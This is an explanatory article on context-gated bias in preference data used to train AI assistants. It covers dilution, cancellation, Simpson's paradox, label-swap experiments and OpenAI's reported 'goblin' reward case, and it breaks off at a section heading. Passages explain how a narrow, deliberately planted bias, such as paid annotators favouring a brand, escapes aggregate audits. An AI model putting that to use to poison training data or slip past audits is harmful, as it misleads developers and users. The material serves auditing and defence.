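# Context-gated bias in preference data: why aggregate audits miss it and how stratified audits can find it

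## What is context-gated bias in preference data?

Each record in preference data holds a prompt, two answers to it, and a label marking which answer a person or an AI model judged better. Developers train AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude partly on large collections of these records because most people can pick the better of two answers, even though nobody has managed to write down a rule for what makes an answer good.

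Preference labels reflect the habits and mistakes of whoever made them. If annotators tend to pick the longer answer regardless of its content, an assistant trained on their choices will tend to write needlessly long answers. A context-gated bias also favours a property that does not make an answer better, but only in some contexts, such as prompts on one topic, prompts in one language, or the batch that one contractor delivered in one week. Elsewhere the labels show little or no such bias.

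Tarrowby is an invented company that makes bags. In one preference dataset, answers that name Tarrowby beat equally good answers that don't far too often when the user asks about travel. When the user asks about school bags or birthday presents, naming Tarrowby makes almost no difference. An assistant trained on these labels may recommend Tarrowby to travellers and hardly anyone else.

### From one comparison to a trained model

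Suppose the prompt is "What should I pack for a week in Lisbon?" One answer lists clothes, chargers and documents. The other gives much the same list and adds that a Tarrowby cabin bag will hold it all. An annotator picks the second. The prompt, the two answers and the annotator's label make up a preference pair.

The annotator probably works for a vendor. As Lambert describes in *Preference Data*, AI companies buy human labels under contracts that may run for about six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Annotators often rate how strongly they prefer an answer on a five- or eight-point scale, but training usually uses only which answer they preferred. The chosen answer only has to be better than the other one, so it may still be incorrect. Many teams use an AI model instead of human annotators to choose between answers.

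The record of the Lisbon comparison therefore contains only a prompt, two texts and a mark next to one of them. It does not show why the annotator chose as they did. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reports that the datasets open to analysis often add a timestamp and sometimes an annotator identifier, but rarely show how long the annotator had been working or what they had read beforehand. This matters because a bias can depend on a condition that the dataset does not record.

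Naming Tarrowby is a feature, a property that an answer may or may not have. The Lisbon pair is an informative pair for that feature because exactly one of its answers names the brand. A pair in which both answers name it, or neither does, gives no direct evidence about whether annotators favour answers that name the brand.

In the classic procedure, developers next train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score. They tie scores to labels with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. For a prompt x and answers A and B with scores r(x, A) and r(x, B), the probability that A beats B is

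$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here, σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance. A one-point lead gives the leader a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%.

Training makes the recorded choices more probable under the reward model by reducing the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) for each pair. If the model initially scores the plain packing list 0.3 points above the list with the Tarrowby bag, it gives the Tarrowby list a 43% chance of winning. When the label marks the Tarrowby list as chosen, the training step raises its score relative to the plain list's. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the score difference equals the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, here 0.57. It would have been only 0.10 if the model had already given the Tarrowby list a 90% chance.

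The model learns almost nothing about bags from one pair, because the two answers also differ in length, tone and many other ways. Over many pairs, those differences average out, but the brand is still more common among the winners. If Tarrowby answers win 80% of travel comparisons against otherwise equal answers, the formula fits best when the name is worth ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39 points. Because the score depends on the prompt as well as the answer, the reward model can add those points for travel questions but not for questions about school bags.

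The last step concerns the policy, the language model that answers users. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the main ways to use the data. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the policy towards higher scores while penalising it for drifting far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model, making each chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Best-of-N sampling draws N answers from the unchanged policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest.

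A reward model returns a single number, so RLHF and best-of-N sampling treat a 1.39-point gain from a brand name the same as a 1.39-point gain from better packing advice. DPO trains directly on the same labels without a separate reward score, so it can learn the same bias.

### A definition

A context is any condition on the prompt, or on how someone labelled it, that is true of some preference pairs and false of others. For a given feature, let w(c) be the share of informative pairs in context c that the answer with the feature wins. Let q(c) be the share it would win if the labels followed answer quality alone. The departure is

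$$d(c) = w(c) - q(c).$$

The bias is context-gated when d(c) is large for some contexts and near zero for the rest. For Tarrowby, w(travel) is 0.80 and q(travel) is 0.50, so d(travel) is 0.30. For the other prompts, w is 0.51 and q is 0.50, so d is 0.01. A large negative d(c) also counts; for example, the labels could be biased against a brand on travel questions.

The most similar formal definition comes from research on bandit problems, in which an algorithm repeatedly picks an action and learns from the feedback. In *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) model an evaluator's score as the true reward, plus a bias that varies with the context and the action, plus random noise. They call an evaluator reliable in a context if the bias stays within a fixed tolerance for every action. Their example is an evaluator who marks arithmetic honestly but sides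 with the user on politics. An algorithm that gives such an evaluator one overall trust score can go wrong in contexts where the bias dominates while "appearing well-calibrated on average". The quantity d(c), by contrast, pools everyone whose labels fall in the context and measures win rates instead of scores. It also needs a tolerance, which the mathematics doesn't determine, because how far d(c) can acceptably be from zero depends on the harm the feature could do.

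q(c) is harder to measure than w(c). Anyone with the data can count w(c), but no dataset records what quality would have justified. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined a sample of 2,500 comparisons used to train several open reward models. When only one answer used a list format, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. The 15.5 points above an even split may not all be bias, because lists are often easier to read. The team then rewrote answers so that the two versions differed mainly in one feature, and asked people to choose again. Of the five features tested, reward models departed least from human majorities on list formatting, disagreeing in roughly 15% of cases, so the annotators' preference for lists was presumably justified in part. Deciding whether a difference between contexts is a fault likewise requires new judgements of quality.

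The definition applies whether or not anyone intended the bias. A d(travel) of 0.30 could arise because the guidelines for the travel batch told annotators to reward specific product suggestions and the model that wrote the answers happened to suggest only Tarrowby. It could also arise because somebody at Tarrowby paid the annotators. Ghasemi and Crowley's bias term is similarly broad, since it covers both evaluators who go along with a consensus and evaluators who don't know enough to judge well.

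### Four things it can be mistaken for

The figures below are invented. For each of five conditions, the number before the slash is the Tarrowby answer's win rate, and the number after it is the win rate that quality would justify.

| What is going on in the labels | Travel prompts | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Context-gated bias | 80% / 50% | 51% / 50% |
| Bias present everywhere | 80% / 50% | 80% / 50% |
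| Random label errors, one label in five flipped | 62% / 70% | 62% / 70% |
| Stable disagreement between two equal groups of annotators | 80% in one group, 20% in the other / no agreed figure | 80% in one group, 20% in the other / no agreed figure |
| Proper preference that depends on context | 80% / 80% | 51% / 51% |

A bias present throughout a dataset is the easiest to catch because every part of the data adds to the overall effect. The usual example is length bias. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) notes that reward models often score long answers highly whether or not they are helpful. An audit can detect this without isolating a particular group of prompts.

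Random label errors behave differently, and a little algebra shows how. If annotators flip a fraction ε of labels by accident, the observed win rate is

$$w = q(1-\varepsilon) + (1-q)\varepsilon = q + \varepsilon(1-2q).$$

As long as fewer than half the labels flip, errors move every win rate towards 50% but not past it. They can make a useful feature look less useful, as in the table, where 70% falls to 62%, but they cannot make a worthless feature look useful. Errors can still confuse an auditor if, for example, only the travel batch had careless annotators, because its win rate would differ from the rest even if nobody favoured or disfavoured Tarrowby.

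Real label errors are common and hard to identify reliably. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examined the test portion of Helpful and Harmless, Anthropic's widely used dataset of crowdworkers' comparisons. An AI judge found errors in 18.4% of randomly drawn pairs. But any two of the study's three AI judges agreed on only 60% to 68% of pairs, and all three upheld 38 of the 191 errors that the first judge confirmed.

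Inconsistent labels may not be random in the sense of the formula. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the least consistent annotators from existing data, and the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Average ratings moved by 13 points on a 100-point scale. Symmetrical noise around a shared opinion would be unlikely to shift an average that far. The inconsistent annotators leaned in one direction, and if such a lean were confined to certain prompts, it would fit the definition of a gated bias.

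Annotators also simply disagree. Two annotators typically agree on only about 65% of comparisons, according to Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. Some of the gap reflects taste or values, and some reflects different readings of the task. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. When both groups label the same mix of prompts, their disagreement looks the same on travel prompts as on all others. It starts to resemble a gated bias when one group happens to label all the travel prompts, because the travel labels then reflect only that group's taste.

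Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that the same person may also judge differently under different working conditions. Long exposure to distressing material, for instance, might change which answers an annotator rewards. If everyone on a shift drifted the same way, they would still agree with one another, so measuring agreement between annotators would not reveal the drift, and adding more labels from that shift would not average it out. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis but no measurements yet. If the hypothesis is right, the drift would be a context-gated bias, with the shift as its context.

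The last row of the table needs the most care because its observed win rates are identical to those in the first. A joke may improve a casual chat but spoil medical advice. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of cautious answers, which people may want in safety-critical settings but dislike in conversation. Pitis and colleagues built a dataset of more than 20,000 examples, paired so that the better answer in one context is the worse answer in another. Their motivating cases include a medical question whose best answer depends on whether the user is a doctor. In all of these cases, w(c) changes with the context because q(c) does, while d(c) stays at zero. Travellers may really be better served by an answer that names a bag known to fit the airline's limits. An auditor who treated every difference between contexts as a defect would remove much of what makes an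 assistant useful.

### What an audit of preference data usually reports

Published descriptions of preference datasets start with size and coverage. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), for example, presents a human-labelled collection of over 40,000 samples that spans science, coding and several languages. This tells readers which contexts the dataset covers, but not what patterns the labels follow within each one.

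Outside audits go further. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the Helpful and Harmless data, in what they believed was the first external audit of any preference dataset. They compared the two portions by size and vocabulary, ran topic models (software that sorts texts by subject), and counted 50 terms for social identities, finding that "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmless portion. They also read about 4,200 of the answers that annotators had chosen as more harmless. Of these, just 11.8% were acceptable refusals or explanations, 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to give a usable answer, and 43.7% were harmful but less so than the alternative.

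Finally, they trained three small language models on versions of the data and found that training on the data could make a model refuse innocent requests more readily for some demographic groups than for others. This behaviour does vary with context, but the counts behind the result record how often certain words occur in prompts, not how annotators treated a feature when those words were present.

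A feature audit comes closer to w(c). For each feature, Bharadwaj and colleagues set aside the pairs whose answers matched on it and counted wins among the rest, which gave 65.5% for lists and 54.4% for technical jargon. On their rewritten answers, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices, so the model rewarded features that people, if anything, mildly disliked.

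Before running such an audit, someone has to think of the features to check. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) automated that step with sparse autoencoders, neural networks that break a text into a small number of active features, which people can often name. Across seven datasets, they traced most of the preference signal to a handful of readable features.

The usual audits also check label quality by measuring agreement between annotators, estimating the error rate, and testing periodically for drift. A standard feature count on the Tarrowby dataset would give a single win rate for the brand across prompts about travel, school bags and birthday presents. If travel prompts were a small enough share of the total, that rate would be close to 50%.

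## Why do statistics over the whole dataset miss it?

A feature's overall win rate is an average of its win rates in each context, weighted by the number of informative pairs each context supplies. A strong bias in a small context barely moves that average, and opposite biases in two contexts can cancel out. A reward model's overall accuracy is the same kind of average, so it has the same weakness.

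### Dilution

Let p be the prevalence of a context, meaning its share of the dataset's pairs, and suppose that informative pairs fall in the context in the same proportion. Suppose also that quality would justify an even split everywhere. If the answer with the feature wins a share 0.5 + d of the informative pairs inside the context and exactly half of those outside, its overall win rate is

$$w = p(0.5 + d) + (1-p)(0.5) = 0.5 + pd.$$

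The overall figure moves by only p times the bias, an effect that statisticians call dilution.

An auditor also has to tell the shift from chance. If annotators ignored the feature, each informative pair would work like a coin toss, and the win rate over n pairs would have a standard error of 1/(2√n). Dividing the shift by its standard error gives a z-score. By convention, a score beyond about 2 in either direction counts as significant, because chance alone produces one that large only about 5% of the time. Of the n informative pairs in the dataset, pn lie in the context, so

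$$z_{\text{all}} = 2pd\sqrt{n}, \qquad z_{\text{context}} = 2d\sqrt{pn}, \qquad z_{\text{all}} = \sqrt{p}\; z_{\text{context}}.$$

In a simplified Tarrowby dataset, 1,000 of the 50,000 informative pairs come from travel questions. The answer that names the brand wins 750 of those and exactly half of the other 49,000. Overall, it wins 25,250 pairs, or 50.5%, for a z-score of 2.2. Among the travel questions alone, the z-score is 15.8, which chance would essentially never produce. Both z-scores come from the same 250 surplus wins, divided by the typical variation due to chance. That variation is about 112 wins in 50,000 pairs but only about 16 in 1,000, as it would be for heads in the same number of coin tosses.

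The table keeps the 50,000 pairs and the 75% win rate inside the context, and varies only the context's share.

| Share of pairs in the context | Overall win rate | Overall z-score | z-score inside the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 55.0% | 22.4 | 50.0 |
| 5% | 51.25% | 5.6 | 25.0 |
| 2% | 50.5% | 2.2 | 15.8 |
| 0.5% | 50.125% | 0.6 | 7.9 |
| 0.1% | 50.025% | 0.1 | 3.5 |

An aggregate test needs about 1/p times as much data to reach the same z-score. For Tarrowby that means 50 times as much, or 2.5 million informative pairs.

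Medical statisticians worked out the same arithmetic for drugs that help only patients with a certain biological marker. If a share k of patients has the marker and the drug does nothing for the rest, a trial that enrols everyone needs roughly 1/k² times as many patients as one that enrols only those with the marker, according to Antoniou, Kolamunnage-Dona and Jorgensen (2017), in *Biomarker-Guided Non-Adaptive Trial Designs in Phase II and Phase III*. That ratio counts only enrolled patients. Doctors have to screen about N/k people to enrol N with the marker, so restricting enrolment reduces the number of people screened only by a factor of 1/k, consistent with the 1/p above. A preference dataset is like the pool of people screened, since the auditor already holds all of it.

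Dilution is this severe only when the effect is absent outside the group. *Drug-Diagnostics Co-Development in Oncology* (Simon, 2013) gives the ratio as 4/(k+1)² for a drug that works half as well in patients without the marker. If k, the share of patients with the marker, is 2%, the ratio is 3.8, compared with 2,500 for a drug that does nothing for patients without it. Likewise, if annotators favoured Tarrowby half as strongly outside travel, the brand would win about 63% of all pairs and any auditor would see it.

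When a website change affects only a few of the users in an online experiment, the other users dilute the measured effect. *Zero to Hero* (2021) describes the usual remedy: measure the effect among affected users, then multiply it by their share of all users in the experiment. This reduces the sampling variance to roughly that share of its original value, so the variance falls about twentyfold if the change affects 5% of users.

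### What a half-point shift could mean

The overall z-score of 2.2 only narrowly passes the usual threshold. About four in ten datasets with the same underlying rates would fall below it by chance, so an auditor relying on this score could miss the bias.

Auditors also test many features at once. Movva and colleagues, for example, set up their sparse autoencoders to find 32 features per dataset. If an auditor tested 32 independent features that had no effect, at least one would look significant about 80% of the time. The standard correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, which raises the threshold to about 3.2. The Tarrowby dataset would have to be twice as large for its effect to reach that threshold.

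Even if the auditor were certain of the half-point shift, it would look trivial next to the effects of ordinary tastes. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots' answers, Movva and colleagues estimate that headings, lists and bold text raise an answer's win rate by 19 points. Informal language raises it by 7 points on Reddit. In another dataset, Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowers it by 34 points. The team read examples and concluded that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what those users had asked. They could not have learned this from the average alone, nor could they have learned how annotators would treat the same words in answers to a question about recycling.

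An overall win rate of 50.5% also doesn't show how the bias is spread across contexts. Tarrowby might win 50.5% of the pairs in every context, which would do little harm. It might instead win 55% of the pairs in a tenth of the data, or every pair in a hundredth of it.

More complex statistical models have the same limitation if they give each feature a single coefficient, as the regressions of Movva and colleagues do. The team also checked whether the prompt helped to predict the labels, found that it didn't, and analysed the answers alone. They suggest, plausibly, that answers often reveal what the user asked. But a gate that covers 2% of the pairs would hardly affect such a check, because the prompt would not improve predictions for the other 98%.

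### Cancellation

With several contexts, the overall shift is the sum of each context's bias multiplied by its share of the informative pairs, so positive and negative biases can cancel. Suppose the annotators who labelled 1,000 questions about school bags disliked Tarrowby as strongly as the travel annotators liked it, so the brand won only 250 of those pairs and half of the remaining 48,000. With the 750 travel wins, the total is 750 + 250 + 24,000 = 25,000, exactly half of all pairs, and the z-score is zero. A larger dataset with the same mix would not reveal these biases, although it would eventually reveal one that was only diluted.

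Partial cancellation is enough to hide a bias, so hiding it doesn't require exact balance, which would be a coincidence. If Tarrowby won 40% of 1,500 school-bag questions instead, its overall win rate would be 50.2%, with a z-score of 0.9.

Opposite preferences are easy to find in real data. Movva and colleagues had an AI judge mark the same features in 10,000 examples from each of several datasets. Flippant jokes raised an answer's predicted win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lowered it in Helpful and Harmless. Arena users strongly preferred an informal tone, while a dislike of informality was the largest effect in PRISM, a dataset whose annotators discussed contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. Preferences about refusals also differ between datasets. None of these preferences is necessarily a mistake. Developers often mix such datasets for training, and a count over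 the mixture could show no preference about jokes even if every group of annotators had one.

### Simpson's paradox

A feature's overall win rate always lies between its lowest and highest rates in the separate contexts. Averaging can therefore shrink or cancel a bias, but it cannot reverse a preference that holds in every context. Such a reversal can happen, however, when two averages are compared. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether annotators favour Tarrowby over rival brands, and counts how often answers naming each brand beat an answer that names none.

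| | Answers naming Tarrowby | Answers naming a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Travel prompts | 160 of 200 (80%) | 560 of 800 (70%) |
| Other prompts | 400 of 800 (50%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| All prompts | 560 of 1,000 (56%) | 640 of 1,000 (64%) |

Tarrowby does 10 points better than its rivals in both contexts but 8 points worse overall. The overall figure is lower because most of Tarrowby's comparisons come from questions where naming a bag doesn't help, while most of its rivals' come from travel questions, where naming any bag does.

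This is Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) recounts the 1951 example that gave it its name. Half of the treated patients recovered, as did half of the untreated. Yet treated patients recovered more often than untreated patients among both men (61% against 57%) and women (44% against 40%). The overall rates were equal because women, who recovered less often than men, made up most of the treated group but a minority of the untreated group.

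A small context is enough for dilution, but a reversal requires the context to be related both to the outcome and to which of the two groups an answer belongs to. If Tarrowby and its rivals had the same mix of travel and other prompts, the reversal in the table would be impossible. Given such an imbalance, a reversal can occur even when the context is large, as in the table, where travel supplies half of the comparisons. Collecting more data in the same proportions would only make the auditor surer of the wrong answer. Simulations cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggest that reversals occur in fewer than 3% of randomly generated tables, though real datasets need not resemble random ones.

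### Why a reward model's accuracy is a poor alarm

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of test pairs on which it gives the chosen answer the higher score. Suppose a model is 70% accurate in every context. Then someone reverses all the labels in a context that holds 2% of the training pairs, and the retrained model learns the reversed preference. Judged against correct labels, its accuracy in that context falls to 30%. Its total accuracy is

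$$0.98 \times 70\% + 0.02 \times 30\% = 69.2\%,$$

a drop of 0.8 points. For comparison, with a test set of about 8,500 pairs, the standard error of a single accuracy figure is about 0.5 points.

Even this small drop appears only if the test labels are correct. If the developer tests on a held-out part of the same dataset, the test labels contain the same reversal. A model that agrees with 30% of the correct labels agrees with 70% of the reversed ones, so total accuracy stays at 70%. A model without the fault would score 69.2% on this test, so a developer choosing between the two by accuracy would pick the faulty one.

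Tarrowby's bias is much milder than a full reversal. Changing 250 labels, or 0.5% of the informative pairs, raises the brand's wins on travel questions from 500 to 750.

Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, criticise accuracy on similar grounds. A reward model may do very well on a fixed test set that resembles its training data and still fail when users make typos or when answers arrive in another language or format. Accuracy also ignores the model's confidence. If the probability it gives to the better answer falls from 90% to 55%, the model still ranks that answer first, so its accuracy doesn't change. The team therefore compares that probability on the same pairs before and after introducing a change such as typos.

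A developer who doubted the test labels might ask annotators to justify their choices. An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) suggests that this would catch few wrong labels. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from Helpful and Harmless. For four of the pairs, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen and asked them to explain why. They did not object in 182 of 200 cases (91%), and 39 of the 50 never objected.

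In 42 cases, participants defended the rejected answer with details from its own text. In another 69, their reasons fitted the answer they had actually chosen, so they apparently remembered something of it. Annotators at work might notice more swaps, because professional tools often keep both answers on screen, while the study's page showed only one. Wu also ran the test on fifteen AI models. Nine accepted the false account of their choice in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six did so in 4% to 33%.

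### An experiment with swapped labels

Wu then measured how wrong labels affect reward models. The training data was the full Helpful and Harmless set of 160,800 pairs, with the chosen and rejected answers swapped in a random 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. Wu trained two kinds of model, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, several times at each rate. Wu tested every model on the same 8,552 pairs, with their original labels.

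Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, swapping 20% by 2.5, and swapping 30% by 4.5. At 50%, where the labels contain no information, accuracy fell by 17.4 points, to the level of guessing. The reward margin, the average amount by which the chosen answer's score exceeds the rejected one's, shrank much sooner. It halved at a swap rate of 16.3% in the smaller model and 32.6% in the larger.

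The difference arises partly because random label errors at these rates shrink a preference without reversing it. The better answer still wins most of the labels, so a model that correctly learns how often each answer wins still ranks the two correctly, but by a smaller margin. For a pair that annotators would decide 70 to 30, the margin should halve when 24% of labels are swapped, a rate between Wu's two figures.

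Accuracy also hides changes that offset each other. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model's verdict changed on 11.3% of the test pairs. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Some of those changes would probably occur between any two training runs.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar pattern on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Replacing 25% of the training labels with random ones lowered accuracy from 84.3% to 80.4%, and replacing 50% lowered it to 75.7%. These rates are not directly comparable with Wu's because a random label is right about half the time, so replacing half the labels is closer to swapping a quarter of them.

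The effect of wrong labels depended heavily on which pairs had them. In two further tests, Wu swapped the labels on 30% of the pairs, choosing those with the smallest margins in one test and the largest in the other. Swapping the smallest-margin pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both models and changed 40% of the smaller model's verdicts, while swapping the largest-margin pairs changed 23% of that model's verdicts and left the signal largely intact.

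A bias like Tarrowby's also matters mainly when the two answers are close in quality. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a bonus of 1.1 points raises the branded answer's chance of winning from 50% to 75% if the two answers are otherwise equally good. If the branded answer starts 3 points behind, the same bonus raises its chance only from 5% to 13%.

Wu used best-of-N sampling on 200 prompts, with up to 64 answers each, to test whether the damage would reach users. Wu measured answer quality with the model trained on unswapped labels. The gain over a random answer shrank as the swap rate rose and disappeared at 50%. Yet the scores from every reward model, including the one trained on 50% swapped labels, increased as N grew. A developer would notice the problem at 50%, where accuracy is no better than guessing. Lower swap rates are more worrying because selection got worse while accuracy changed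 little.

Large errors have gone unnoticed in practice too. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. People discovered the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

Wu varied how many labels were wrong and how close the swapped pairs were, but not which context they came from, so applying the results to context-gated bias is an inference. Random swaps at moderate rates weaken the model's preferences everywhere but barely change accuracy, because accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, not on the margin. A gated reversal instead makes the model prefer the wrong answer, but on too few pairs to change overall accuracy much. The average margin would also be a poor way to detect the reversal. If chosen answers lead by 1 point on average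 and the lead becomes −1 in a context with 2% of the pairs, the overall margin falls only to 0.96.

Better tests did detect Wu's random swaps. One compared five training runs on swapped labels with five on the original labels and found the corruption at every rate, including 10%. McNemar's test needs only one model of each kind. It takes the test pairs that exactly one of the two models gets right and checks whether one model is right on significantly more of them. It detected the corruption in 64% of comparisons at the 10% rate and in all comparisons at higher rates. But these methods require several trained models or a reference known to be clean, and Wu points out that developers normally have neither.

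Even with a clean reference model, McNemar's test would be weaker if the auditor ran it on all contexts together, because the other contexts would dilute the effect. Suppose 2% of Wu's 8,552 test pairs, or 171, fall in a context where the audited model has reversed its preferences. In that context, it gets about 120 pairs wrong that the clean model gets right, and about 51 right that the clean model gets wrong. Suppose also that the two models differ on 10% of the other pairs through ordinary variation, with each right equally often. The z-score is then about 2.2 over the whole test set and about 5.2 inside the context.

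## Where do such biases come from, and have any reached deployed models?

A preference can become tied to a context when labelling or scoring works differently there. Different people may judge the answers, they may follow different guidelines, or a software fault may corrupt only certain records. Outsiders can seldom trace a chatbot's habits to such a cause, because companies publish little about their training data. In April 2026, however, OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to a reward it had designed for a single personality setting.

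### OpenAI's goblins

ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and each choice added a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. The instruction for "Nerdy" was to be an enthusiastic mentor and "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI trained the model for this style with a separate reward signal, which turned out to give especially high scores to metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

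According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first checked for the habit in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff were looking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to count those too. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. Neither rise looked especially alarming at the time, since a word can nearly triple in frequency and still be rare, and a single use of "goblin" in an answer is harmless.

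The overall count had therefore caught the change, but it gave no clue to the source. A few months later, with GPT-5.4, creatures became more common still, and OpenAI split ChatGPT's traffic by personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of "goblin" mentions. All other settings together supplied 97.5% of responses and 33.3% of mentions, so the ratio of mentions per response was

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx \frac{26.7}{0.342} \approx 78.$$

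On average, responses in the Nerdy setting mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as responses in other settings. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly across settings.

The same figures show why the overall count was a better warning sign here than an overall win rate would have been. If Nerdy responses had mentioned goblins only as often as the others did, the total would have been about a third of its actual size, so a setting with 2.5% of the traffic nearly tripled the count. By contrast, because a win rate can't exceed 100%, a context with 2.5% of the informative pairs can move an overall win rate of 50% by at most 1.25 points. Counting works well for a rare word, but only if someone thinks to count that word.

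To find the cause, staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. An auditor would examine informative pairs in much the same way. The Nerdy reward stood out because it scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. A reward unaffected by those words would have done so in about half.

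OpenAI does not give the number of datasets or the size of the advantage. If there were only 21 independent datasets, 76.2% would mean 16 of them, and chance would produce a result at least that high about 1% of the time. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the words from that of the style, because answers with goblins were probably more playful, and the signal was supposed to reward playfulness. Training would have made goblins more common whether the signal favored the words or the style.

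This accounted for goblins under the Nerdy prompt, but they also appeared without it. OpenAI applied the reward only in the Nerdy condition, so staff tracked how often the words came up during training with and without the prompt. Both rates grew by nearly the same proportion, so the ratio between them barely changed. A habit can therefore spread and still look concentrated. If both rates tripled, Nerdy answers would still mention goblins 78 times as often as other answers, but users would see three times as many mentions as before, with or without the prompt.

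OpenAI suggests that a feedback loop contributed. Playful answers, some of which mentioned creatures, earned high rewards, and the model's answers then went into the data for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used "goblin" and "gremlin" more than GPT-5.4 had. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) later trained a goblin habit into small open models and saw it spread from some system prompts to others.

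OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause, so the company instructed Codex to avoid mentioning goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*).

There is strong evidence that the Nerdy reward caused the excess under the Nerdy prompt. The habit was concentrated under that prompt, and the reward scored creature answers higher in direct comparisons. However, this evidence comes from OpenAI's account of its own data, and OpenAI has not reported training the same model again without the signal, which would be the most direct test. It is less certain why the habit spread beyond that prompt. OpenAI says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer from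 the Nerdy training.

The case also concerns a reward signal rather than human preference labels, though it still fits the pattern of a context-gated bias. OpenAI does not say that human labels caused the signal to favor answers that mention goblins. It mentions preference data only as one place where such answers might end up and so reinforce the habit.

### Different annotators for different prompts

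Annotators can produce the same pattern without anyone making a mistake, because companies send different kinds of prompts to different people. HelpSteer3-Preference, the human-labelled collection described earlier, reports where its annotators lived. The table gives four countries' shares of the annotators for each part of the dataset.

| Country | General | Science and mathematics | Coding | Multilingual |
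|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 2.8% | 2.5% | 19.9% | 0.2% |
| Canada | 10.8% | 10.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |
| Australia | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| China | none | none | none | 12.9% |

There are good reasons for such differences, since coding prompts need programmers and Chinese prompts need people who read Chinese. Wang and colleagues' figures show that the group of annotators varies with the kind of prompt, but not that people in different countries judged answers differently, let alone wrongly. If a contractor had taught its programmers to favour code with many comments, for example, that preference would appear only in the coding labels. An auditor could not separate it from the real demands of coding unless some people outside the group had also labelled coding prompts.

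Annotators who share an employer also tend to share instructions, software and schedules, so their labels may not be independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate the consequence with a standard formula from survey statistics. If labels come in groups of n and the correlation within a group is ρ, the variance of an average grows by a factor of

$$D = 1 + (n-1)\rho.$$

For groups of 200 people who each supply one label, D is 20.9 if the correlation is 0.1. A thousand annotators would then provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation among annotators of preference data, so 0.1 is an assumption.

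The z-scores in the previous section treated every pair as independent. If Tarrowby's 1,000 travel labels came from five such groups, the z-score inside the context would fall from 15.8 to about 3.5. It would still be significant by the usual convention, but with only five groups, one contractor's taste could account for much of the result.

An AI judge can have the same effect as a single contractor. GPT-4o rated the new comparisons used in the DPO training of Tülu 3, an open chatbot from the Allen Institute for AI. If a developer used one AI judge for coding and people for everything else, the judge's peculiarities would affect only the coding labels. The uneven allocation of annotators is well documented, but HelpSteer3's figures do not show whether it produced any bias.

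### Annotators under strain

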